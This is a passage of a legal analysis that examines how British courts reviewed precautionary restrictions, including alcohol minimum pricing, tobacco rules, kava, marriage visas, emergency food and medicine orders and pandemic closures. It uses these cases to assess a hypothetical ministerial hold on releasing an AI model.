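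Scotland also had the advantage of defending an Act that an elected parliament had debated and passed. The Act placed a fairly light burden on the businesses it affected. Retailers could still sell every product, at a higher price, and keep the extra money, whereas a hold stops the sale of a model altogether.

### What happened when the policy began

Minimum pricing started on 1 May 2018 at 50p a unit. The case had delayed it for five years, because ministers had promised not to bring the Act into force until the litigation ended (MacCulloch 2017, *Minimum Alcohol Pricing is Appropriate & Necessary*).

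Wyper, Mackay and colleagues made the main estimate of minimum pricing's effect on health in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (2023). They compared Scottish figures from the 32 months after the policy began with the trend since 2012, using England, which had no minimum price, as a control. They counted only conditions caused entirely by alcohol, such as alcoholic liver disease. They estimated that deaths from these conditions were 13.4% lower than they would have been without the policy, or about 156 fewer a year (95% confidence interval 69 to 243). If that is roughly right, and the effect would have been the same in earlier years, the five-year delay led to about 780 deaths. A judge deciding whether to suspend a safety measure until trial might bear that figure in mind, although nobody had it during the delay.

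The result for hospital admissions was weaker. They were 4.1% lower, but the confidence interval ran from an 8.3% fall to a 0.3% rise, so the change was not statistically significant. Admissions for long-term conditions clearly fell. Those for acute conditions, such as severe intoxication, may have risen, but the figures are too uncertain to tell.

Public Health Scotland combined this study with many others in its final report of June 2023. It found strong evidence that the policy had reduced deaths, and thought it likely that hospital admissions had fallen overall. Alcohol sales fell by 3%. It found no consistent evidence that the policy had affected ambulance callouts, emergency department visits or crime, or that it had harmed the drinks industry as a whole. Retailers generally made up for lower sales with higher prices.

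Opponents of the policy correctly pointed out that recorded alcohol deaths had risen. By the end of 2020, Scotland's alcohol death rate was higher than at any time since 2012. But the rate had also risen in England, and the researchers were estimating how many people would have died without the policy. If 1,000 people would have died and only 866 did, the policy reduced deaths by 13.4%, even if 850 had died the year before.

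The estimate is therefore only as good as the comparison with England. The last ten months of the study fell during the Covid pandemic, which changed how people drank in both countries. Wyper and colleagues adjusted for the strictness of each government's restrictions, but restrictions are an imperfect guide to how much people drank at home. Critics could also question the evaluation's independence, because the Scottish Government funds Public Health Scotland and members of the evaluation team had written some of the studies they were assessing, as the report disclosed. These connections are a reason to read the methods carefully, but they don't show that the numbers are wrong, and the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

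The more serious criticism concerns people dependent on alcohol. Public Health Scotland found limited evidence that they drank less, and some evidence from interviews that the poorest of them came under greater financial pressure. Holmes and colleagues think many very heavy drinkers probably did cut down, because deaths from liver disease and alcohol dependence fell quickly, which could only happen if people already ill drank less. Both may be right, since a policy can save some dependent drinkers and leave others with less money for food.

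The Sheffield model had predicted an average of about 100 fewer deaths a year over 20 years, so the estimated reduction in deaths came sooner and was larger than expected. The model had also predicted an average of more than 1,900 fewer hospital admissions a year, while the later estimate was 411. The comparison is rough, because the Sheffield figures also covered illnesses that alcohol only partly causes. Still, the model seems to have been right about the direction of the effect and which groups would benefit most, but less reliable about the amounts.

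### The renewal and the 65p price

The Scottish Parliament voted in April 2024 to keep minimum pricing, which the sunset clause would otherwise have ended that month. The price rose to 65p a unit on 30 September. Most of this increase made up for inflation, since 50p in 2018 was equivalent to about 63p by the end of 2024. More than 20 health organisations have asked for automatic increases, according to Alcohol Focus Scotland's *Leading health organisations demand urgent action on alcohol deaths*.

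In January 2026 Holmes and colleagues estimated that, compared with a 50p minimum, a 65p minimum would reduce drinking by 12% and prevent 3,385 deaths over 20 years. A judge would need to know that these estimates assume the minimum rose to 65p in 2019 and that both prices then kept up with inflation. The actual increase came after years of inflation, when 50p was worth only about 40p in 2018 money and 65p about 52p. In the same model, moving from 40p to 50p reduces drinking by about 3%, which is probably closer to what the actual increase will achieve.

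The first results since the increase are encouraging but prove little. Alcohol killed 1,152 people in Scotland in 2025, the first full year at 65p, down from 1,185 in 2024, according to SHAAP's *Scottish Health Action on Alcohol Problems welcomes fall in alcohol deaths* (2026), a statement by a campaign group that supports the policy. Deaths among women rose, and a 3% change in the total over one year could easily have other causes. Nobody has yet published a controlled study of the new price. Wales introduced a 50p minimum in 2020 and raised it to 65p on 1 October 2026. The Welsh Government's *Alcohol price rules change in Wales to help save lives* (2026) gives a forecast of more than 900 deaths prevented over 20 years.

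The tax alternative has also changed, because in 2023 the UK reformed alcohol duty so that stronger drinks are generally taxed more. *Public attitudes towards the UK alcohol duty reforms* (McMillan, Perman-Howe and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 83 people in its focus groups thought this was fair, though they found the accompanying 10% increase too small to affect what they bought. If the drinks industry brought its case again today, it could point to an existing tax based on strength, and the government would need a model comparing the minimum price with that tax.

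## Lasting restrictions made on incomplete evidence

Scotland defended its minimum alcohol price with a detailed computer model and a clause that would end the policy after six years. British ministers have also imposed restrictions with no end date, sometimes on much weaker evidence. The courts upheld bans on cigarette vending machines, branded cigarette packets and a herbal remedy called kava when businesses challenged them, but ruled against a higher minimum age for marriage visas, which ministers had introduced to deter forced marriages.

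| | Vending machines (2011) | Plain packaging (2016) | Kava (2005) | Marriage visas (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Children buying cigarettes | Branding that encourages smoking | Liver damage | Forced marriage |
| Main evidence | Surveys of children, test purchases | Consumer research, early results from Australia | 70 suspected cases, advice from two expert committees | Ages of known victims, divided opinion on the rule |
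| What was missing | How many children would get cigarettes elsewhere | Long-term results from any country | Proof of cause, number of users | How many forced marriages the rule would prevent |
| Standard | EU proportionality, applied leniently | Proportionality, with the judge assessing the evidence | Mostly ordinary common-law grounds | The four proportionality questions |
| Result | Government won 2–1 | Government won | Government won | Government lost 4–1 |

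### Cigarette vending machines

In 2010 Britain had about 50,000 cigarette vending machines, mostly in pubs, hotels and clubs. They accounted for only about 1% of tobacco sales, but a child could use one without speaking to anybody. When councils in England tested some of the machines, 58% of those tested sold cigarettes to under-18s.

The government at first preferred to have staff check the customer's age and then unlock the tobacco vending machine by remote control. It would consider a ban only if children were still buying from the machines two years later. The industry supported this plan and developed the equipment, which worked in 80% of trial purchases. But in October 2009 the MP Ian McCartney persuaded the Commons to amend the bill so that ministers could ban the machines but could no longer regulate them. Ministers banned them, and Sinclair Collis, a subsidiary of Imperial Tobacco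 that owned about 20,000 machines, sued.

Officials had tried to put a money value on the benefits, and Sir Anthony May went through their arithmetic in the High Court's *Sinclair Collis Ltd v Secretary of State for Health & Anor* (2010). In the 2008 version, 17% of regular smokers aged 11 to 15 named vending machines as a usual source. Many children named several sources, so officials reduced this to 7.5%. The children smoked an average of six cigarettes a day, 7.5% of which is 0.45. Officials calculated that smoking 0.45 fewer cigarettes a day would let each child live about 18 days longer, and valued those days at £2,500. For 130,000 young smokers, that came to about £324 million. Officials then cut the total by between 50% and 90%, because some children would get their cigarettes elsewhere.

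May called this "assumption upon assumption" and described some of the assumptions as guesses. The best estimate for a ban also changed from a net loss of £245 million in December 2008 to one of £398 million in November 2009, and then to a net gain of £116 million two months later. The last figure was positive only because officials had started to count the health benefits to adults. They had a reason to count them, since a ban affects adults and an age check doesn't, but they started at a time that suited the case for a ban.

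The court upheld the ban anyway. May readily accepted the simpler judgment that some children would smoke less if they couldn't use the machines, and he doubted that the figures had influenced Parliament much. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Case summary*, he held that a court should not interfere with an Act restricting imports to protect health unless it was "manifestly unreasonable or inappropriate".

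The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. UK Human Rights Blog's *The last tango of the fag packet machine?* (2011) describes three rather different judgments. Lady Justice Arden thought a public health measure should fail only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Lord Neuberger accepted that the government had to choose the less restrictive of two suitable measures, but would not overrule its view of which was more appropriate unless that view was manifestly wrong. The companies also argued that nobody had shown a ban would reduce smoking. Tobacco Control Laws' *Regina (Sinclair Collis Ltd) v Secretary of State for Health* (2011) reports that the court answered by citing international guidelines, which treat the machines' "very presence" as advertising. The guidelines give a reason to object to the machines, but they are hardly evidence of how much a ban would reduce smoking.

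Lord Justice Laws dissented and would have quashed the ban. He agreed that ministers should have wide discretion on public health. But in his view a minister must still ask whether a milder measure would work, and the discretion affects how readily a judge accepts the minister's answer. He thought the minister had failed to consider the merits of age checks, and that Parliament's amendment did not excuse her, because the Act allowed her to ban the machines but did not require it. Arden, by contrast, saw the minister and Parliament as partners in a single project, with the minister as the junior partner.

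Laws seems to have been closer to the law as it developed. In *Lumsdon v Legal Services Board* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that the "manifestly inappropriate" test applies mainly to the EU's own measures, and that judges generally review national rules that restrict trade more strictly. His view of the facts is more debatable. Officials had compared the two options at length in 2008, and a device that fails in one in five trial purchases is an imperfect substitute for a ban. But that comparison had favoured the age checks, and a vote in Parliament then changed the policy. Without such a vote, a minister who rejected a milder alternative to a release hold would find Laws's argument much harder to answer.

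### Plain packaging and the rival experts

In 2015 Parliament approved regulations that removed logos and colours from cigarette packets, leaving the brand name in a standard typeface. The large tobacco companies challenged them on 17 grounds. In *R (British American Tobacco (UK) Limited) v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), Mr Justice Green in the High Court rejected all 17 on 19 May, the day before the rules took effect.

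Only Australia had tried plain packaging, starting in 2012. Parliament acted before anyone had fully analysed the Australian results, because it thought waiting would endanger health. It relied mostly on surveys, focus groups and psychological tests of how people react to packets. By the time of the hearing, both sides also had figures on Australian smoking rates.

The companies said these figures proved that the policy had backfired. They argued that when every packet looks equally drab, smokers have less reason to pay for an expensive brand, so they switch to cheaper cigarettes and smoke more because each one costs less. This could be true, and good enough data would show whether it was. But statistical analyses by the government's experts suggested the opposite, as did a 2016 Australian government review.

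The companies submitted 25 expert reports and the government submitted five. Green graded them by asking questions that a scientific journal or a competition regulator might ask:

- Had other researchers reviewed the work?
- Was the expert writing about a subject within their own field?
- Did the report deal with earlier research that contradicted it?
- Could somebody else check the data and the assumptions?
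- Had the expert compared the conclusions with the company's internal documents?

The last question was especially damaging. American courts had forced tobacco companies to disclose more than 50 million pages, which showed that the companies often said one thing in private and another in public, for instance about marketing to children. Almost none of their experts had used this material. Green went through the government's criticisms one by one and found them valid wherever he could check them against the court file. He thought some of the companies' reports were of high quality but others "resembled diatribe rather than expert opinion". He added that even a Nobel Prize winner's report loses much of its value if nobody can verify it.

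Green said that his decision on proportionality did not depend on these criticisms of the companies' experts. He found that the government had "simply proven" its case, and that the flaws in the companies' evidence reinforced this. He also rejected the argument that a higher tax would have worked as well. On the question of fair balance, he thought the savings in public money clearly exceeded the companies' losses, and that it would be wrong to consider only money when children's addiction was at stake. The companies lost their appeal that November, as Litigation Letter's *Court of Appeal upholds tobacco packaging regulations* reported.

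Green applied his standards to everybody's evidence, so they could count against either side in a dispute over a release hold. A developer's expert who ignored the company's own safety tests would face the same criticism as the tobacco experts, and so would a minister who relied on government tests that no outsider could examine.

Green also feared that technical disputes would overwhelm judges like him, who must now reach their own conclusions on proportionality using the latest evidence. Sound challenges might then fail only because the judge could not work out the statistics. In principle this confusion should count against the government, which has to justify the restriction, but Green evidently expected it to count against the claimant.

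### Kava

Kava is a drink made from the root of a Pacific plant, and some people in Britain took it for anxiety. Two sets of rules banned it from medicines and food from 13 January 2003, according to NutraIngredients' *UK kava kava ban upheld* (2006). Of the four cases, only this one involved serious uncertainty about the hazard. Nobody had established that kava damages the liver, whereas everyone agreed that smoking and forced marriage do great harm.

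A health minister, Hazel Blears, described the evidence on kava in Hansard's *HC Deb 26 February 2003 vol 400 cc623-5W* (2003). Regulators in seven countries had received 70 reports of suspected liver damage. Only three mentioned a liver biopsy, and 20 gave no date for the illness. Blears warned that such a report does not necessarily mean the medicine caused the reaction. Nobody knew how many people took kava or how many cases had gone unreported, so nobody could calculate the risk. Seventy cases would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were 70,000 users, but one in a million if there were 70 million. Almost half the dated cases were from 2001, which might reflect a growing danger or just doctors looking for the problem after hearing about it.

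The government had expert support. The Committee on Safety of Medicines considered warning labels, weaker doses, prescription-only sale and doing nothing, but recommended a ban, as did the Medicines Commission. Eleven other European countries had prohibited or suspended kava, or had never had it on the market. Edzard Ernst, a professor of complementary medicine at Exeter, disagreed. BakeryAndSnacks' *UK kava kava ban upheld* (2006) quotes him as saying that kava worked and that, "looking at the total risk, it is safer than synthetic drugs".

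Health shops challenged the kava ban and lost in the High Court in 2003 and the Court of Appeal in 2005, but the appeal was mainly about what the ministers knew. According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, the court held that a minister cannot rely on facts that only officials know, and must personally learn enough to take every legally relevant matter into account. The minister who signed the medicines order met this test because her briefing recorded that Ernst disagreed and summarised his reasons.

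In *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health*, the public consultation had wrongly left out compulsory warning labels. The court did not quash the order over this omission, because the government had already considered and rejected a more drastic alternative. The judges were also unhappy that they had seen only a description of the minister's briefing. If the parties had not accepted that the description was accurate, the judges said, "we would have required the briefing to be produced".

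The case is therefore weaker support for precaution than it looks. The appeal judges considered the information adequate, according to a Scotsman report reprinted in Nutraceuticals World (2005), but they did not apply the four proportionality questions to the ban, so they never had to weigh 70 doubtful cases against the benefit to everyone who took kava safely. The decision suggests that a ban can survive ordinary judicial review before anyone has proved the cause of the harm, at least if expert committees recommend it and the minister is told about the main dissenter. Ministers had also promised to review the evidence again after two years, and they kept the ban after doing so.

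### The marriage visa age

In November 2008 the Home Office raised the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21 for both spouses. A Chilean student, Mr Aguilar Quila, and his British wife, Amber Aguilar, were among the couples who challenged the rule. The government accepted that they had married for love. She had a place to study languages at a university in London, but moved with him to Chile and later to Ireland.

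As Lord Wilson complained in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Quila and another) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the government had never tried to estimate how many forced marriages the rule would prevent. According to the judgment, the government's Forced Marriage Unit gave direct support to 44 actual or potential victims aged 18 to 20 in 2006, and to 69 in 2007. In the same years, the Home Office granted 3,940 and 1,945 marriage visas to people of that age. Even if the real number of victims was ten times higher and every case involved a visa, about nine in ten of the couples in 2006, and two in three in 2007, would still have married freely.

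Lord Wilson thought such comparisons were hardly worth making, because the unit's figures included marriages that had nothing to do with visas and missed victims who never asked for help. He listed ten questions that the Home Office could not answer. Among them were whether parents might force a daughter to marry anyway and keep her abroad until she was 21, choose a husband who already had the right to live in Britain, or buy a false birth certificate. The government's own guidance listed 13 possible motives for forcing a marriage, only one of which was helping someone get UK residence or citizenship.

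The Home Office had commissioned a Bristol University study, which advised against raising the age, but declined to publish it because of weaknesses such as a biased sample. A committee of MPs asked for conclusive evidence that the change would deter forced marriages. The Home Office replied that reports of forced marriage peaked from the age of 18 and fell sharply by 21, which was evidence about the hazard but not about the effect of the rule. The Home Office also called the burden small because the rule would affect less than 3% of marriage visas. Lord Wilson pointed out that this was still a vast number of people.

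The rule passed the test of rational connection, since a few more years might help some people resist their parents. It failed the requirements that it go no further than necessary and strike a fair balance. Lady Hale added that it could make things worse for some victims, who might have to stay married until they were old enough to sponsor their husbands.

Lord Brown's dissent is persuasive that conclusive evidence was never going to exist, because victims of forced marriage have good reason to hide. He thought an elected government should make the judgment. He also had newer evidence from a prosecutor, who had told MPs that several hundred women had avoided forced marriages because of the rule. Germany, Austria and the Netherlands had similar rules. But the majority were not demanding certainty. The Home Office knew roughly how many young couples the rule would keep apart, and it had never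 seriously asked whether the likely benefit justified separating them, which it could have done without finding hidden victims.

### Why the government lost only the visa case

The amount of evidence does not explain the courts' decisions. The prosecutor's figure of several hundred women supported the visa rule at least as well as 70 unexplained liver cases supported the kava ban. The government won the vending machine case even though the estimates for that ban changed by more than £500 million in two months.

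A better explanation is that the visa rule seriously harmed thousands of people who had no part in forced marriage, such as Amber Aguilar, and the government never properly weighed that harm. Tobacco companies, by contrast, were selling the product that caused the disease.

This fits the two tobacco cases fairly well. The vending machine ban also affected innocent people, since most users were adults, but they could still buy cigarettes in a shop. The companies suffered much more, and many expected to close. But the minister had at least considered this harm, and judges let governments override business interests more easily than family life. If the visa rule had made travel agents lose some bookings instead of separating couples for up to three years, it would probably have survived on the same evidence.

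The kava ban does not fit this pattern well. People who took kava safely lost all access to it, and nobody knew how many of them there were. A very similar gap in the evidence defeated the visa rule. The most likely reason for the different result is that the kava appeal was about briefing and consultation. A court applying the four questions might still have upheld the ban, given the expert advice and the severity of liver damage, but the government would have had to say much more about the users.

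Parliament's involvement is only part of the answer. Parliament chose the vending machine ban over age checks and voted for plain packaging. Lord Wilson refused to treat Parliament's limited control over immigration rules as democratic approval. But the kava ban was a ministerial order, and ministers also made the immigration rules.

A release hold would partly resemble both the tobacco cases and the visa case. The developer would be a business losing money on the product that caused the concern, which helps the minister's case. Most of its customers, however, would be as harmless as the couples in *Quila*, though they would have to wait only 60 days. The minister would be wise to estimate how many such customers there are and how much they would lose from the delay. The developer could probably provide this information before the order, unlike the number of future cyberattacks.

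## Emergency and temporary bans

The ministers who banned kava had advice from two expert committees before they acted, but a minister who wants to stop a model's release next week might have only a few days of test results. In similar positions, British governments have used emergency powers to stop the sale of a cheese, restrict a group of medicines and close churches. These cases are the closest precedents for a release hold.

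### One maker's cheese

In May 1998 a child fell ill with E. coli O157, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure. The source appeared to be unpasteurised Caerphilly cheese made by R. A. Duckett, a small Somerset firm. The Health Secretary made an emergency order that stopped all trade in Duckett's cheese, regardless of batch. The order also affected James Aldridge, whose Eastside Cheese Company bought cheese from Duckett and matured it in Surrey. In a Commons debate that June, an MP warned that the "hygiene police" had to be sure of their facts, because they could destroy a business overnight (Hansard, 1998).

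The Food Safety Act 1990 allows an emergency order if it appears to the minister that selling a food "involves or may involve imminent risk of injury to health". The word "may" means the minister can act while the hazard is still uncertain. In this case, nobody knew which other cheeses contained the bacteria. Testing could not settle the question quickly, because the bacteria spread unevenly through a cheese and fewer than 100 of them can make someone ill, so one clean sample proves little about the rest.

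Aldridge's company won in the High Court. Council food officers could already seize suspect cheese under another section of the Act, which entitled the owner to compensation if the food turned out to be fit to eat. The emergency order provided no compensation, and the judge thought using it was disproportionate when the milder power was available.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Ex parte Eastside Cheese* (1999). The milder power required officers in each area to find the cheese, seize it and take it before a magistrate, while the order applied at once to everyone who had any. Lord Bingham said that a minister who must judge scientific evidence under "the urgent pressure of events" should have some room for error. A ban on everything Duckett made was easier to justify because nobody could separate the safe cheese from the dangerous in time.

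A minister could use the same reasoning to hold back a whole AI model when only some of its abilities are worrying, if nobody can yet separate them. A hold on every model the developer makes would be harder to justify. Two cheeses from one dairy can differ without anybody noticing, but copies of a model are identical, so testers can find out which models can break into networks by examining one copy of each. The minister would need a reason to suspect the other models, such as similar training, and a reason why nobody could test them first.

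### The emergency order on puberty blockers

Puberty blockers are drugs that pause the physical changes of puberty. Regulators have licensed them for children who enter puberty too early, but doctors have also prescribed them, outside the licence, to young people distressed by a conflict between their gender identity and their sex. Supporters say the drugs relieve this distress and prevent bodily changes that are hard to reverse. Critics say nobody has shown lasting benefits or knows enough about the long-term effects.

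In April 2024 the Cass Review, which the paediatrician Hilary Cass had led for NHS England since 2020, published its final report. It found that puberty blockers suppressed puberty as intended, but found no good evidence that they reduced gender-related distress. Bone density suffered during treatment, and the Review raised concerns about possible effects on brain development. It recommended that doctors prescribe the drugs for such distress only as part of research. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health accused the Review of using evidence selectively.

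Seven weeks later the Health Secretary, Victoria Atkins, and Northern Ireland's health minister signed an emergency order under the Medicines Act 1968. For three months, pharmacists in Great Britain could not supply the drugs to under-18s on new prescriptions from doctors elsewhere in Europe. British private doctors could not start new patients on them for gender-related distress, except in a clinical trial. Anyone who broke the order risked up to two years in prison.

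TransActual, an organisation that works to improve life for transgender people, challenged the order together with a 15-year-old transgender girl. Mrs Justice Lang dismissed their claim in *R(TransActual CIC and Anor) v SSHSC and Anor* (2024). The claimants did not ask her to decide whether the drugs were safe, and she did not do so.

Under the Act, ministers must normally consult an expert committee, and organisations representing the people affected, before they restrict a medicine. They can skip this consultation if they think an immediate order is "essential" to avoid "serious danger to health". Such an order lasts three months at most, although ministers can make another. Lang read these words strictly and said that "essential" means more than "necessary", and that "serious" means towards the top of the scale.

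The claimants could find only two earlier emergency orders since 1968, one for a baby tonic that contained lead and the other for a herbal ingredient that causes rapid kidney failure. In both cases doctors knew what the substance did to people. The Cass Review had mostly found gaps in knowledge, and it never said that puberty blockers were a serious danger to health. The claimants argued that the Act requires an actual danger, and that the precautionary principle could not make a possible danger sufficient.

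Lang replied that nobody had asked the Cass Review that question. Ministers had to answer it themselves, using all the evidence, and they could take a precautionary approach where the science was uncertain. She called the Review "powerful scientific evidence" that the drugs were potentially harmful, and gave it more weight because NHS England and the professional body for GPs had acted on it.

"Potentially harmful" is still much weaker than "serious danger". The judgment mostly deals with this difference by leaving the decision to ministers, because the Act refers to their opinion. The judge applied the stricter form of rationality review and asked whether a reasonable minister could have thought the condition was met. The claimants would have had a much better chance if the Act had required the judge to decide for herself whether the danger was serious.

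### What made the order urgent

The drugs had been in use for years, so the government had to explain why it could not wait the five or six months that the ordinary procedure would have taken. It mainly cited overseas prescribers. GenderGP, an online clinic registered in Singapore, had publicly rejected the Cass Review and said it would continue to prescribe. British regulators could not discipline its doctors, and pharmacists struggled to check their prescriptions. Officials also feared that patients would rush to start treatment before a ban, because the government planned to let existing patients continue.

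The claimants suggested preventing a rush by announcing that anyone who started treatment during the consultation would not count as an existing patient. The judgment does not deal with this suggestion directly. But the announcement would not have solved the larger problem, because overseas doctors could still have prescribed the drugs until the consultation ended.

Urgency excused the lack of consultation, but the research had already been done. The Cass Review had taken four years, commissioned systematic reviews of the published studies and met more than 1,000 people. Lang rejected the argument that Atkins should have ordered another scientific assessment, because Atkins already had the best one available. A minister with four pages of AISI test results could argue only that a better assessment would take longer than the developer was willing to wait, which may well be true but is a weaker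 position.

Officials talked to regulators and to organisations representing doctors and pharmacists, but not to any group representing patients. TransActual wrote to ask for a say five days before the order and got no reply. The judge held that this was lawful, because Parliament had removed the duty to consult in emergencies. The talks that did take place came mostly after Atkins had made up her mind in principle, so they did not count as a consultation that the government had to conduct fairly. (The government's own memorandum had called them one, and the British Medical Association complained.)

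In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury lost because it gave the bank no warning, although the Act it relied on did not expressly require one. The Medicines Act, by contrast, says when ministers must consult and when they need not. If an AI Act contained a similar exception for emergencies, a developer might have no right to a hearing before the hold began. The developer could still argue that an order aimed at one company is different from a general rule about a medicine.

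Officials warned Atkins that the order carried risks too, because vulnerable patients might harm themselves if their treatment stopped suddenly, and some might turn to illegal suppliers. She let existing patients continue, provided that a British doctor took over their prescriptions. The claimants' lawyers could find only one GP willing to do this, and their witnesses described severe distress and suicide attempts after the ban. The Cass Review had found that the evidence did not show that treatment reduced the risk of suicide. Lang accepted that existing patients were having difficulty getting care, but thought this was a problem with how the policy was carried out and did not make the order unlawful. She told the NHS and the department to consider improvements before another order was made.

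A judge applying the four questions from *Bank Mellat* would have had to weigh those effects against the benefits. But the claimants relied on the right to private life only to argue that the government should have consulted the girl or people who could speak for her. The judge therefore did not apply the four questions to the ban, though she thought a challenge on that basis was very unlikely to succeed.

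The Labour government that took office in July 2024 renewed the emergency order twice and extended it to Northern Ireland. In December, after the Commission on Human Medicines advised that continued prescribing posed an unacceptable safety risk, the government made the restrictions indefinite and promised to review them in 2027. Emergency orders covered almost seven months despite the three-month limit, but the limit meant that ministers had to get the expert advice they had skipped before they could make the ban indefinite.

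### Lockdown and the closed churches

On 26 March 2020 the government made it a crime in England to leave home without a reasonable excuse. Simon Dolan, a businessman, and two other people challenged the lockdown and lost. The Court of Appeal gave its reasons in Burnett, King and Singh (2020), *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*.

Dolan's lawyers argued that the evidence for lockdown was uncertain, that the Imperial College modelling was unreliable and that the government should have protected the most vulnerable instead of restricting everyone. They pointed out that only 253 people under 60 had died of Covid in hospital by about 12 May. The judges replied that many younger people had needed intensive care, and that doctors were still learning what the virus did. In March 2020, for example, nobody knew about long Covid. The government could rely on its own experts, and the fact that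 others disagreed was "neither here nor there".

The judges thought the interference with private and family life was so clearly justified that the claim was not worth a full hearing. They allowed ministers and Parliament a wide margin of judgment, partly because Parliament had approved the rules, though only some weeks after they took effect. The lockdown rules would expire after six months. The Health Secretary had to review them every 21 days and end any restriction as soon as it was no longer necessary. On the limits on gatherings, the judges said there were "powerful arguments" that restrictions with an end date and regular reviews were proportionate.

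In January 2021, as cases rose and a new variant spread, the Scottish Government closed places of worship for private prayer as well as services (Greene, 2021, *Closing Places of Worship and COVID-19*). Twenty-seven church leaders challenged the closure in court. In *Philip v Scottish Ministers* (2021), Lord Braid held that it disproportionately interfered with freedom of religion. He also held that it was unconstitutional because of the independence of the church (Baldwin, 2021, *Banning Public Worship during the Pandemic?*).

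Lord Braid reached his decision "without in any way questioning the science" behind the closure, according to an extract published by Religion Clause (2021). The government lost because it had not shown that a milder measure would fail. Until that month, churches in the areas with the strictest rules had been able to hold services for up to 20 people, with distancing. The Law Society of Scotland's *When the twa kingdoms collide* says that ministers had not met their burden on this point. Cranmer's *COVID-19* quotes the judge's warning that he had not decided that it was safe for churches to open, or that no restrictions were justified.

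The right to worship partly explains why the two cases ended differently. Lord Braid regarded online services as a poor substitute, and The Herald reports his view that the government could not make Christians accept "worship lite". The two courts did not disagree about worship, because the judges in *Dolan* left the closure of English churches undecided. They did so because the rules had changed and another case on the subject was waiting for a hearing.

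Dolan also asked the court to replace one national policy with another, which would have meant predicting how a new virus would spread if most people went about their lives. The church leaders wanted something Scotland had already tried, having allowed small services in December 2020. By January 2021 ministers had ten months' experience of the virus and could have explained what had changed since December. The faster-spreading variant was a real change, but they still had to show why it made even a small service, or one person praying alone, too dangerous.

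Grez Hidalgo (2021), in *Hercules comes to Scotland*, criticises the judgment, partly because a court can nearly always find a less intrusive option. Lord Reed shared this worry in *Bank Mellat*, and it is fair when judges invent the alternative, but it has less force when the government has recently used that alternative itself. For example, a minister who had let a developer sell a previous model with its safeguards on and its weights kept private would need a good reason to refuse the same arrangement for the next one.

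### Ignoring a risk that nobody had proved

Ministers can also lose a case for taking too little care. In March 2020 hospitals discharged patients into care homes to free beds for people with Covid. Government guidance did not tell the homes to isolate new arrivals who had no symptoms. Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers died in care homes, took the government to court.

In March 2020, nobody had yet proved how far people without symptoms spread Covid-19, but scientists increasingly thought they could spread it. On 13 March the government's chief scientific adviser said on the radio that this looked quite likely. In *R (Gardner) v Health Secretary* (2022), the High Court held that the government's guidance on discharging hospital patients to care homes was irrational because it did not advise homes to isolate patients without symptoms for 14 days where practicable, unless they had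 tested negative. The judges found no evidence that ministers had considered the risk these patients posed to residents. The families' human rights claims failed, and the court did not hold that hospitals should have stopped discharging patients.

The government lost *Gardner* under the less demanding rationality test, even though it had made the decisions only weeks into a new pandemic. The risk was plausible and potentially fatal, the precaution was easy to take, and nobody had properly considered it. If AISI told a minister that a model could attack hospital networks and the minister never considered the warning, someone harmed by a later attack could cite *Gardner*. A minister who considered the warning and decided against a hold would be in a much better position. A hold is also far more burdensome than giving people separate rooms, so the case gives little support for asking a court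 to make a reluctant minister impose one.

### How the evidence needed changes over time

Urgency can justify acting without evidence that would take months to gather, but it is a poor reason to ignore something a minister could learn in an afternoon. In the invented case, nobody could measure the model's real-world danger before its launch on 1 March, but an official could ask the developer whether it would sell access with the safeguards on and keep the weights private. The court upheld the cheese order because the alternative was slower. If the developer's alternative is available at once, the minister needs a reason for rejecting it on the day of the order.

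This excuse also weakens with time. On the first day of a hold, a judge might well accept three successful break-ins out of ten as a reason to stop and look more closely. By day 60, the testers would have had two months to try the model with its safeguards on, or against defended networks. If the minister then renewed the hold using the same four-page summary, the court would want to know what work had been done since the hold began. No judge has stated this as a rule for emergency powers, but it fits the difference between the first lockdown and the church closures.

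Regular reviews help the minister because they limit the harm a mistake can do. If a hold had the same 21-day reviews as the first lockdown, the minister would have to reconsider it on days 21 and 42, and lift it early if network operators had repaired the weaknesses. Scotland's alcohol law also had a review and a sunset clause, but its ministers had five years to report on the results. A review after three weeks is useful only if someone is collecting new evidence in the meantime.

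A short hold also costs the developer less, so the minister needs less evidence of benefit to show a fair balance. But shortening a hold can reduce its benefit. If network operators need 45 days to repair the weaknesses, a 60-day hold would give them enough time, while a 20-day hold would cost the developer much less but might achieve almost nothing. The minister should therefore base the length on how long the repairs will take, since it would be difficult to defend a number that merely sounds moderate.

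### Suspending a hold before trial

Courts can move quickly, but a 60-day hold could easily end before a judge decided whether it was lawful.

| Restriction | Took effect | First ruling | Days between | Position by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lockdown in England | 26 March 2020 | 6 July 2020 | 102 | Already replaced |
| Church closures in Scotland | 8 January 2021 | 24 March 2021 | 75 | Due to end two days later |
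| Puberty blockers order | 3 June 2024 | 29 July 2024 | 56 | Five weeks left |

Only the puberty blockers ruling came within 60 days, with four days to spare. The court had sped up that case by considering permission and the full claim at a single hearing. The Scottish churches won, but ministers had already planned to let them reopen on 26 March, so the ruling let them reopen only two days earlier.

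The interim relief hearing, in the first week or two, may therefore matter most to a developer. The Court of Appeal considered the test for interim relief in *R (X) v Ofsted* (2020), in which a school wanted to stop Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, from publishing a report until the court had heard the school's challenge. The judge first decides whether the claim has a real prospect of success. If it does, the judge weighs the risk of suspending a lawful measure against the risk of leaving an unlawful one in place. This comparison, called the balance of convenience, includes the public interest in letting a public body do its job. The courts want compelling reasons before stopping a body like Ofsted from publishing its findings.

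The developer in the invented case could probably meet the first requirement, because the minister's file contains nothing about milder measures. It would have more difficulty showing that the balance of convenience favours lifting the hold. The developer might never recover its lost sales, but the minister could reply that money would not repair the damage from a large cyberattack. Neither side has to prove its fears at this stage, and a judge with a few hours to read the papers would probably leave the hold in place if the danger looked plausible.

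The length of the hold makes this harder for both sides. In *NWL v Woods* (1979), Lord Diplock said that when an interim decision will effectively end the dispute, the judge should give proper weight to each side's chance of winning at trial. That would apply here, since most or all of the 60 days would have passed before a trial, while a suspension could make the hold pointless within an hour. The judge would have to examine the test results and the milder options more closely than is usual at an interim hearing. A developer with a strong case would welcome this more than one with a merely arguable case.

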